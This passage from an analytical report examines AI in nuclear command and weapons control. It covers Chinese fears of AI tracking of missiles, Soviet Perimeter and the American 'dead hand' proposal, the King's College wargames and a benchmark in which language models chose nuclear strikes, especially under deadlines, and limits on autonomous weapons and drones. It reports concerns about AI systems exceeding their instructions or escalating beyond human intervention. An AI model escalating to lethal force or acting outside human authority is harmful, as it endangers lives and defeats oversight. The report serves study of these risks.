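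A rival cannot see how the saved time will be used. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that AI and other technologies could cut the American nuclear decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) reports this, citing a *New York Times* investigation of 23 November 2026 that drew on more than 100 Chinese studies. The 90-second figure is hypothetical and hard to reconcile with Blair's timeline, in which the president's briefing alone takes six minutes. Still, it shows how the speed that Mineiro presents as time for an American president to think can look in Beijing like an ability to strike before China reacts.

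China's obvious response is to become faster too. According to Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*, the academy's researchers believe that Chinese leaders could have to choose between launching on warning and risking their whole arsenal. La Nouvelle Tribune's account of the same investigation does not mention this choice, so Al Bayan's claim is weak evidence of Chinese thinking. The Pentagon's report that China is making progress towards launch on warning is better evidence of where its forces are heading, but it does not show that AI is the reason.

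Chinese specialists also worry about their own systems. Two military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information. If both countries rely on AI for warning, an error on one side could lead that side to raise its readiness, which the other side's software would correctly detect and report as a threat.

Conventional forces could also speed up a crisis. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a project for the British Foreign Office, concludes that faster and more connected non-nuclear command systems are potentially destabilising, because they increase the risk of miscalculation and give attackers more ways into them. Weapons may also leave less time to decide. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that hypersonic gliders, which use AI-enabled navigation and control, cut decision time to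 under ten minutes. That probably overstates the role of AI, since the time is lost mostly because radar confirmation comes later.

Cyberattacks can also limit decision time. American and Chinese specialists quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* fear that an AI system might interfere with a country's nuclear command network and leave its government minutes to decide whether it was under attack. The government could not easily tell a deliberate attack from an AI system that had malfunctioned or exceeded its instructions. One of the specialists, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, warns that exchanges between automated attackers and defenders could escalate too quickly for people to intervene.

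### Can AI find the weapons meant to survive?

AI could reduce decision time more by finding missiles than by speeding up warnings. A government can wait out an attack if it expects its mobile missiles or submarines to survive. Shanahan warns that if a rival could reliably locate these weapons, the government might lose confidence in its ability to retaliate, which would strengthen the incentive to strike first. The government could respond by dispersing its missiles earlier, keeping warheads on them in peacetime, planning to launch on warning or pre-delegating authority. Each of these steps raises readiness or takes the decision away from leaders.

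An attacker needs very good tracking to escape all retaliation. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an enemy destroys every one it can locate at the moment of attack. If the enemy has a 95% chance of locating each launcher, five survive on average, and the chance of finding all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. At 99% the chance is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. These figures assume that the chance of finding each launcher is independent of the others, but a breakthrough that exposed one hiding method could expose many launchers at once.

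*Може ли изкуственият интелект да промени ядреното сдържане*, the Bulgarian version of an analysis by Carnegie Endowment researchers Winter-Levy and Lalwani, explains why such tracking is hard. Even advanced sensors may miss a missile under a bridge or fail to distinguish a submarine from ocean noise. An attacker would also have to destroy hundreds of targets on land, in the air and at sea almost simultaneously. Rivals would respond by hiding their forces better, as they have done throughout the nuclear age.

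Even imperfect tracking can frighten the other side. A country left with five launchers out of 100 might doubt that their missiles could get through the attacker's defences. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the *New York Times* that China must consider whether the United States could combine AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, added that China fears an attack as soon as any weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move. If so, dispersing missiles in a crisis would become dangerous, and China would have a reason to disperse them earlier or launch sooner. This evidence concerns fears and possibilities, and does not show that AI can already find China's hidden missiles.

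Two former American officials disagree about whether submarines can stay hidden as AI develops. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who was responsible for arms control at the National Security Council, says he does not think AI is close to making the oceans transparent. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, doubts that such large vessels can stay hidden and would not count on it even for the next five to ten years, though he would still build the new Columbia-class submarines. Neither measures how far detection has improved, so they disagree mostly about how much to hedge. Vaddi suggests that even a 10% increase in risk could change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

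Vaddi also explains why the United States is unlikely to give up better tracking. In peacetime, the United States would like its rivals to have secure forces so they are less likely to panic, but its war plans include attacking those forces. He imagines conventional weapons that loiter near mobile launchers and strike quickly on command. These could let Washington keep fewer nuclear weapons, but the launchers' owner would have very little warning and might reasonably see the weapons overhead as preparation for a first strike.

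### Perimeter and the American "dead hand"

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter for a different problem, the fear that its leaders would die before they could order retaliation. Bruce Blair made it widely known in the West in 1993. Much of what outsiders know comes from him, from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on it, and from David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009).

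By these accounts, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but did not adopt it. In the version that entered service in 1985, senior leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. Sensors would then look for the shocks, flashes and radiation of nuclear explosions, while the system checked whether its links to the leadership still worked. If the sensors detected explosions and the links were dead, a few duty officers in a deep bunker could launch special command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but Russia has not published how it works now or whether officers still launch the command rockets.

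Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. A Soviet leader who received an unclear warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow a real attack, even one that killed everyone in the Kremlin. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions, so Perimeter would do nothing. Phillips's plan for no launch on warning has the same safeguard. The argument would hold even if Washington knew nothing about the system, because it concerns the Soviet leader's state of mind.

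This argument is reasonable but limited. Perimeter could reassure a leader who feared dying before giving the order, but it could not protect missiles in their silos, so a leader who feared losing those still had a reason to launch early. It also left a decision about nuclear war to a few officers who might know only that something had exploded and that they had lost contact with Moscow. No public evidence shows that any Soviet or Russian leader ever waited because of it.

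In 2019 two American specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed something similar in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They feared that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would soon leave a president too little time to receive a warning and respond. They suggested an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct American forces according to responses decided in advance. As they described it, the system could be more automatic than Perimeter, which by most accounts left the last step to officers.

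Shanahan, then a serving general in charge of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, publicly rejected the idea that year. He strongly supported military AI but made an exception for nuclear command. In 2025 he still thought that the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions, or reducing the human role in them, probably outweighed the benefits. McGuire also objects, arguing that Russia automated its chain of command because it did not trust its people to carry out a launch order, whereas the United States expects its crews to obey and has planned extensively for the death of its leaders. Yarynich gives a different explanation for Russia's choice, but both motives could have been present.

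The false-alarm calculation is another argument against automatic retaliation. A machine that launched in response to a crisis alarm with a 91% chance of being real would be wrong about one time in eleven. Requiring confirmed nuclear explosions before launch would remove most of that danger, but the system would then no longer protect weapons that the first explosions destroy, and protecting them is a large part of the case for acting quickly.

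Britain reassures its leaders without such a machine. Its prime minister writes "letters of last resort" telling submarine captains what to do if they lose all contact with the government. The letters also delegate a decision in advance, but the prime minister chooses the instructions without a deadline. Hays notes that there is no public evidence that American submarines carry similar instructions.

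### Would a military hand over the decision?

An AI Frontiers article argues that no government is likely to let AI order a nuclear strike. Political leaders tend to trust their own judgement, and authoritarian ones are especially unwilling to share power. Militaries also have little practical need for AI to make this decision. AI helps them track thousands of moving targets and repeat attacks quickly over weeks of fighting, whereas nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have mostly chosen beforehand. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

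That is fairly persuasive about the final order, but less so about everything before it. Vaddi expects AI to help find mobile missiles, which are nuclear targets. Neuman told the 2025 conference that the United States would lose if it did not consider AI for nuclear command, so at least some officers do feel pressure to adopt it. A list of project requests may also leave out the most secret work.

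Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the *New York Times* that nobody is giving launch decisions to AI, but AI will now shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch. Some of that influence may come from outside NC3, through intelligence reports or conventional targeting systems whose users never thought of them as nuclear. Shanahan therefore wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, because a president may have no time to ask in a crisis.

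## How do AI models advise when a deadline is set?

Staff who ask a language model for options during a nuclear warning would probably tell it how long the leader has to decide. If that deadline makes the model recommend harsher action, the leader could gain a few minutes from faster planning but get worse advice. Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises for several years, but the evidence on deadlines comes mainly from one set of games.

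### The King's College simulations

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three AI models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

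Both sides moved at the same time. In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal and the action did not have to match. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option had a number, but the models received only the descriptions. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a lead of five points won the game.

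Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. In the other 12 games, the scenario set a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the end won.

These deadlines limited the number of moves, not the time for thinking. A model went through the same three steps on its last turn as on its first. The games can therefore show how a model acts when told that this is its last chance, but not what happens when someone has seven minutes to decide instead of an hour.

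### Games with and without a deadline

Only GPT-5.2 changed much when a deadline was set. The wins in the table exclude each model's game against itself. On the ladder, 80 is a full conventional assault and 125 is the lowest nuclear step.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average action, no deadline | 187 | 183 | 78 |
| Average action, deadline | 198 | 180 | 200 |
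| Games won, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won, deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Claude's average action hardly changed, but it won every game without a deadline and lost most games with one because GPT-5.2 stopped giving way. Wins are therefore a poor measure of how a deadline changed a model's own choices, and nuclear use is a better one. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use on one of the six sides it played without a deadline (its game against itself counts as two) and on all eight it played with one. If deadlines made no difference and the sides were independent, a split that uneven would occur by chance about three times in 1,000.

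One of these games was a contest for mineral rights that ended on turn 15, and the loser got nothing. GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", ordered a limited nuclear strike, and won.

Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. In the First Strike scenario, both sides were told that hesitating meant "total annihilation" and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, they were told that their opponent planned to overthrow their government and that they had to consider all options despite the nuclear taboo. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that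 the deadline was the cause. His results give this some support. Neither state was threatened with destruction in the mineral contest or a territorial standoff, yet GPT-5.2 still peaked at between 450 and 950 in them, whereas it never went above 450 without a deadline.

Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would have provided much better evidence. An appendix mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier First Strike rounds with no enforced deadline, but it gives no figures for those rounds.

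The scoring also made a last-minute strike attractive. The game ended at the deadline, so a model that used nuclear weapons on the final turn never faced retaliation, whereas a real government would still have to deal with the aftermath. Until one side had used a nuclear weapon, threatening to destroy cities gained no more territory than a much lower nuclear threat, which made first use more advantageous. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but under these rules a concession usually gave territory to the opponent.

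He suggests that GPT-5.2's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to steer it towards answers that people prefer. This may have given GPT-5.2 a strong but not absolute preference for restraint, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He has no access to OpenAI's training, so this remains a hypothesis.

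### What the 95% figure counts

Many news reports quoted the finding that nuclear weapons featured in 95% of the games. The paper uses that number for two different things, as the table shows.

| Level on the ladder | Example | Games that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 and above) | Announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" | All 21; both sides in 95% |
| Tactical use (450 and above) | A nuclear strike on a military target | 95% |
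| Strategic threat (850 and above) | Targeting major cities and demanding surrender | 76% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | A nuclear attack on the capital and cities | Reached three times |

King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the 95% figure for nuclear signalling in its headline and for tactical nuclear use further down. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* uses the figure for tactical use, meaning that 20 of the 21 games had at least one tactical detonation.

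Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives lower figures of about 75% for tactical nuclear use and about half for strategic threats. It may have counted sides instead of games. Each model played 14 sides, and Payne's rates for each model imply that 32 of the 42 sides (76%) reached tactical use and 18 (43%) made strategic threats.

The word "use" is not quite exact either. The count includes every choice at 450 or above, but the options at 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities, so a game could count as nuclear use without anyone firing a nuclear weapon.

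Counting by game also makes nuclear use sound more common than it was, because a single such choice makes the whole game count. The two sides made 658 choices over 329 turns. A table in the appendix shows 28 choices at 450 or above before a game's last turn. Even if both sides had also chosen 450 or above on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11% of all choices.

All-out nuclear war was the rarest outcome, and it depended mostly on the simulation's accident rule. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps higher, never lower. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen levels 725 and 950. Gemini chose the third deliberately, on the fourth turn of a First Strike game. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique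 on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from this result. The title is accurate for these games, but the ratio reflects the accident rule and is not an estimate of how real nuclear wars might start.

### Earlier and later tests

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind. As *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, five models responded to a simulated 14-day crisis by choosing from 27 actions, which ranged from negotiation to starting a war. All of them escalated at first, and their later escalation followed no predictable pattern. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that most of their actions were peaceful and nuclear ones were rare. It adds that a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues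 found similar results with 12 newer models.

These experiments had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a two-move game about a conflict between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on the instructions, since asking a model to write out a team's discussion gave different results from asking it only to state the team's actions. Payne leaves out this dependence when he summarizes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts.

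A larger test comes closer to the work of an adviser. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts. Half of the scenarios concerned escalation. The researchers varied the countries and wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to every model five times.

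In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22% depending on the model. The models also often recommended no escalation, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 58% of its answers. The rate of nuclear use is closer to Payne's figure of at most 11% of choices than to his 95% of games, although the two tests define use differently. These scenarios did not award territory to whoever escalated furthest, which may help explain the difference from Payne's results.

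Jensen and colleagues tested pressure, though not deadlines, by adding one sentence saying that the state's survival was in danger and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This raised the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use by 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2, which also played in Payne's King's College games. The largest increase was 8.3 points, for DeepSeek-V3.2, and five of the eight models showed no significant change. Alarming language alone therefore seems to have a modest effect on GPT-5.2, which slightly strengthens the case that the deadline mattered in Payne's games. This is not strong evidence, because answering one multiple-choice question is very different from playing a long game against an opponent.

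The country a model advised affected its answers more than the added sentences did. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear answers was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. In an earlier benchmark, described in *Managing Escalation*, models were most aggressive when they played countries such as the United States. That benchmark covered foreign policy more broadly, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat one test as a measure of a model's general character.

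The advice varied between runs, which is the most awkward finding for anyone who wants to use it. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 21% of these prompts, GPT-5.2 recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asks once, with a few minutes left, would not know that asking again might produce different advice.

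### From simulated leaders to real advisers

The King's College models made the decisions themselves, whereas a model in a real headquarters would more likely summarise reports or draft options for someone else. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists and influence their discussions (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne also expects militaries to use models soon in combat decisions below the nuclear level.

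This is a good reason to study the models, but it does not show that a model that strikes when playing a leader would recommend a strike when advising one. The people receiving the advice might also reject it or trust it too readily, and none of these experiments measured how they would respond.

Panda and Reddie (2026) object more broadly, in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, that wargames exist to study human judgement, so games between models provide data about models and very little about how people would behave in a crisis. They find the escalation unsurprising because much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Models learn from these texts, but not from the private discussions in which officials are more doubtful.

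Panda and Reddie's objection is strong against using the games to predict what leaders would do, as Payne does when he treats the results as evidence about deterrence theory. It is weaker against his warning about decision support, which requires only data on models. They also misread one of his findings when they write that he blames training on human feedback for the escalation. He suggests that this training made GPT-5.2 more restrained.

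Payne anticipates the criticism that his states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union, and so might have prompted the models to replay the Cold War. He replies that each model played both sides and kept its characteristic behaviour on either. This makes it less likely that a model was imitating one superpower, but the Cold War setting could still have influenced all three models.

A model playing a leader in a simulation does not risk dying or losing a city. Payne suggests that fear helps restrain human leaders and that models may lack it. Human players in a wargame do not face those risks either, so comparing models with them is fairer than comparing models with presidents.

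Newer versions have replaced all three models, as Payne expected. GPT-5.2's response to deadlines may have disappeared, or it may now also appear in models that did not show it before.

### A more informative test

Researchers could start by repeating the territorial standoff from the King's College games with and without its 12-turn limit, changing nothing else. Jensen and colleagues recommend running each prompt several times and changing the order of the options, which would help separate a real effect from noise. The crisis should also continue past the deadline, so a last-minute strike has consequences.

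That would test the models, but real decision time also depends on the people using them. Human teams could face the same warning with either seven minutes or an hour to respond, and with or without a model's help. The test should include both real and false warnings, because a team that never responds would score best if all of them were false.

The scoring should include reversals as well as escalation. Suppose a team raises its alert level after a satellite warning, and a radar then detects nothing. Standing down is a good decision, but a score based only on the highest level reached would not record it. A model might also affect reversals more than first decisions, if its confident early assessment makes people slower to change their minds.

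*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an online experiment in emergency medicine in which 35 clinicians worked through time-critical cases under three conditions: no AI, an AI summary of the information, and a summary with recommendations. The same comparison would be useful for military staff, because a government might allow a model to summarise reports but forbid it to recommend a strike.

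The main obstacle is the number of teams needed. Suppose 20% of teams without a model escalate too far, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. By the usual statistical formula, they would need about 80 teams in each group. Testing two time limits, each with and without a model, would require four groups, or about 320 teams. Far fewer would be enough if each team worked through several cases under different conditions, as the clinicians did.

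## How are authority and readiness arranged for weapons that act in seconds?

A ship's crew may have 55 seconds to judge a slow sea-skimming missile and three seconds to judge a fast one. If eight slow missiles arrive together, the crew has less than seven seconds for each. The crew cannot consult a superior in that time, so commanders exercise most of their authority beforehand by deciding what crews may fire at, how much the computer does without approval, and where and for how long those permissions apply.

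### Weapon control status

Weapon control status is a standing order that sets what air defence units may fire at without further permission. Army Study Guide, a website that reproduces US Army training tasks, lists three levels. Under weapons hold, a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under weapons tight, it may also fire at aircraft it has positively identified as hostile. Under weapons free, it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly.

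| Aircraft | Hold | Tight | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as friendly | No | No | No |
| Unidentified | No | No | Yes |
| Identified as hostile | No, except in self-defence or on a formal order | Yes | Yes |

The choice between weapons tight and weapons free matters only for unidentified aircraft. Suppose a radar shows 100 aircraft, and the crew correctly identifies 60 as friendly and 20 as hostile. The other 20 are unidentified, and 15 of them are friendly and five are enemy. Under weapons tight, the crew may fire only at the 20 aircraft identified as hostile and must let the five unidentified enemy aircraft pass. Under weapons free, the crew may fire at 40 aircraft, of which 15 are friendly. Weapons free is therefore much safer in airspace that friendly and civilian aircraft have been told to avoid.

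Air defence warnings use a separate scale. Red means an attack is imminent or in progress, yellow means one is probable, and white means one is improbable. A commander can declare red and still keep weapons tight, which brings crews to their weapons without giving them wider permission to fire.

In a US operation, the area air defence commander sets both scales and can delegate that authority to regional or sector commanders, and from there to tactical units. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding advisory that summarises joint doctrine, recommends delegating air defence authority to the lowest practical level. It warns that at bases inside the United States, coordination with local, state and federal agencies could delay the response unless commanders arrange it in advance.

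The right of self-defence applies at every level, although it may not extend to defending others. Even under weapons hold, therefore, a crew that wrongly believes it is under attack may fire. The crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* believed this in 1988 when it shot down an Iranian airliner.

### One engagement in three modes

Weapon control status limits what a crew may fire at, and the operating mode determines how much of the work the crew does. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a U.S. Department of Defense specification, requires warship manuals to describe what the ship's combat system can and cannot do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes. The table shows how a simplified version of each mode handles the same incoming missile.

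| Step | Manual | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar return becomes a track | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Identifying the track | Operator | Computer proposes; operator can correct it | Computer, using preset rules |
| Pairing the threat with a weapon | Operator | Computer recommends | Computer |
| Firing | Operator | Computer, after the operator approves | Computer, unless the operator stops it |
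| How a person prevents the launch | By doing nothing | By withholding approval | By ordering a stop before the launch |

Real systems combine these modes. Patriot, the US Army's main air defence missile system, has separate settings for identification and engagement. A U.S. Army (2016) manual for early versions describes identification as automatic or manual and engagement as automatic or semi-automatic. With automatic identification and semi-automatic engagement, an operator approves each shot, but the computer may already have labelled the aircraft hostile. Manual identification would let a person judge at a stage where a mistaken label is easier to correct, though it takes longer.

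Patriot's software also ranks the threatening targets. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the software then either engages them or waits for the operator's command, and the operator can override any automatic engagement.

Aegis, the combat system on many American destroyers, lets a crew write rules in advance, called "doctrine statements", that describe a threat by features such as its speed, height and direction. In the most automatic mode, Auto-Special, the ship fires at any track that matches the description. The captain therefore exercises judgement about a particular missile mostly when the rule is written, which may be hours before the missile appears. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes a further safeguard, a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch that must be in the right position before any of the ship's weapons can fire.

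The Phalanx gun has the least time because it fires at a range of only about 1.5 km. A missile at 300 m/s covers that distance in five seconds, and one at 1,000 m/s in 1.5 seconds. In its manual anti-aircraft mode, the gun tracks the target and recommends firing, and an operator presses the button to fire. In automatic mode, it opens fire by itself, and the operator can press a hold-fire button. Five seconds might be enough for an operator who already suspects a mistake, but not for one who first has to work out what the gun is tracking.

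Crews can destroy some of their own missiles in flight, but they cannot recall shells fired by a Phalanx gun. In American practice, an order to cease fire lets interceptors already in flight continue, whereas an order to hold fire requires crews to stop those as well if they can.

Weapons at high readiness can still require several actions before they fire. The Federation of American Scientists' *Weapon Posture 1*, a page of US Navy training material, describes a posture in which crews have installed the firing devices and the commander may allow automatic tracking and engagement, but operators still have to take further steps before any gun or missile can fire.

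### Limits on area, time and target

Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that human approval or veto of a particular strike comes far too late to guide what an AI system does, and that people should make their choices earlier. Military Times' *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) supports this with the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose operators pressed a key to continue after frequent and mostly meaningless error messages. The machine gave six patients overdoses, three of them fatal. An operator who approves every shot in a missile attack might develop the same habit.

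People set limits in advance, and the weapon operates within them without further supervision. The most familiar limit is on area. Around an air base, commanders can establish a base defence zone, which extends no further than the reach of the base's short-range weapons and has its own procedures for aircraft entering and leaving. Pilots know where the zone is, so its boundary protects them as well as restricting the gunners. The US Navy has a similar arrangement at its missile submarine bases in Georgia and Washington state, where civil aviation authorities prohibit flights overhead. Entering the prohibited area alerts the security force but does not in itself make an aircraft a lawful target.

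Time and target type matter as much as area, and the three limits multiply. If r is the number of harmless objects matching the target description that appear per square kilometre per hour, a weapon searching an area A for a time T will on average encounter

N = r × A × T

of them. Suppose, for illustration, that r is 0.001, the area is 100 km² and the search lasts two hours. N is then 0.2, which gives about an 18% chance of at least one such encounter if they occur independently. Halving both the area and the time reduces N to 0.05 and the chance to about 5%. A narrower target description lowers r, but the weapon may then miss enemy vehicles that look slightly different.

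These limits work best against missiles at sea, because very little else flies a few metres above the waves at 300 m/s towards a warship. They are weaker on land, where "a radar that is transmitting" describes both an air defence battery and the radar on a school roof in Horowitz's example. INSS's *Losing the Loop* says that human authority over a weapon that selects and attacks targets within a defined mission moves to the weapon's design and authorisation. Responsibility also spreads across everyone who built, tested and approved the weapon, so if a rule is badly written, it may be hard to establish who should have noticed.

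### Drones that finish an attack without a link

A ship's automatic defences stay near the people responsible for them, who can switch them off between attacks. An attack drone, however, flies away from its operator, often into jamming that cuts the radio link, and the operator may not see what has changed at the target.

On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones hidden in trucks struck long-range bombers at several Russian air bases. Ukraine's security service said that when some drones lost their signal, software flew them along a planned route and triggered the warhead at the designated target. It has not published how many drones completed their attacks this way. Baines's *The human firewall* also describes Ukrainian drones that lock onto targets when their links degrade.

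How much judgement this removes depends on when a person chose the target. Suppose an operator selects a vehicle on the video, and the link fails when the drone is 1 km away. At 100 km/h, the drone will arrive 36 seconds later. An ambulance might stop beside the vehicle in that time, but a person has at least looked at the target. If the drone spends 20 minutes searching for any vehicle of a certain type, nobody has judged the particular one it hits. In both cases the drone finishes the attack without a link, so a rule that covers only what happens after link loss would apply equally to both.

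By 2026 the same issue was arising one level higher in the chain of command. In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, one crewed aircraft directs several autonomous drones, and designs for drone "motherships" would let a lead machine divide a task such as suppressing air defences among a swarm. An operator who lost contact with the mothership would no longer be able to supervise any of its drones.

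ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper that calls for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal attacks, argues that autonomy fundamentally conflicts with human control because it is most useful where communications fail and no human can act as a fail-safe. The argument is strong for drones that search for targets, but weaker for a ship's gun, whose crew can stop it without a long-distance link.

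### What can lower readiness mean for software?

A missile crew can lower readiness by storing the warhead in a depot. The obvious equivalent for a weapon run by software is to switch it from automatic to semi-automatic mode, which an operator can reverse in a second and an outside observer cannot see. The de-targeting agreement of 1994 had the same weakness. Measures that take longer to reverse require something physical or a permission that must come from outside the weapon. The times below are rough estimates.

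| Measure | Protects against | Does not protect against | Cost in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions kept unloaded | Any firing, whatever its cause | Errors after loading | Minutes to hours |
| A person arms the weapon by hand | Software faults and remote intrusion before arming | A person who arms it on bad information | Seconds beside the weapon; minutes from elsewhere |
| Authority that expires unless renewed | Outdated orders and weapons out of contact | Errors before the permission expires | None with a working link; no response after a long outage |
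| Weapon stops attacking when the link fails | Attacks without supervision | Errors while the link works | None with a working link; otherwise the attack fails |
| Firing circuit separate from analytical software | A fault in the analysis firing a weapon directly | Bad analysis that a person believes | Seconds to minutes to pass on the target |

Keeping munitions unloaded gives the most protection, but a ship with 92 seconds between seeing a missile and being hit cannot start loading then. It could keep its guns unloaded in a friendly port and load them when the air defence warning rises from white to yellow. Like nuclear re-alerting, this works only if the warning comes early enough. For attack drones, being kept unloaded is usually a small disadvantage, since a crew preparing a raid has time to fit the warheads.

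Arming by hand suits weapons with people nearby. A key or a pin delays a ship's crew by a few seconds, or not at all if they arm the weapon when tension rises and leave it armed. But while the weapon is left armed, the key or pin gives no protection, and the crew depends on the operating mode again. On a drone, a pin that someone removes before take-off prevents accidents on the ground but gives no protection in the air.

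Authority that expires is easiest to judge by how often it must be renewed. Suppose a weapon's permission lapses unless headquarters renews it every 30 minutes. If headquarters wants to withdraw permission but cannot reach the weapon, the weapon could remain active for up to 30 minutes, or 15 on average. If an enemy jams the link for two hours, the same rule disables the weapon for at least an hour and a half. A short interval is therefore reasonable for attack drones but dangerous for a base's defences, because it lets an enemy turn them off by jamming the link. The renewal signal may also depend on networks that the military does not control. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026) notes that much of the expanding computing and telecommunications infrastructure is civilian-owned.

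Choosing what a weapon does by default when it loses contact involves the same trade-off. A drone can return, land, circle until the link comes back or continue its mission. Returning is safest when the target may have changed, while circling keeps the attack possible but uses fuel and leaves the drone exposed. For a defensive gun, continuing to fire within its zone may be the better default, since an incoming missile is still a threat after the link fails. The defaults should therefore differ between weapons, and crews need to know them before they lose contact.

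Keeping firing circuits separate from analytical software prevents a faulty assessment from causing a shot without human action, but a person can still act on the error. In the spring of 2026, an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying components related to nuclear weapons, and American forces nearly boarded it. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, which attributes the account to the Department of War, quotes a defence specialist as saying that an analyst had apparently used a chatbot. The chatbot was not connected to any weapon. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* also warns that such tools can cause misidentified targets and unintended escalation even when a human formally remains in control.

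All of these measures compete with pressure to act faster. In a memorandum of 5 November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of requests to employ counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction". Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth wanted no delays from "self-imposed restrictions". Drone incursions over US bases are a real problem, and slow approvals can leave a base undefended. But if officials have to record delays and denials but not hasty approvals, they have a reason to approve requests they would otherwise question.

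### Nuclear safeguards as a model

Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), an opinion article by a former nuclear war planner, proposes applying practices from nuclear command to the most dangerous AI systems. It calls for a named person who remains accountable, authenticated orders, records that investigators can check, and dual control wherever the harm would be irreversible.

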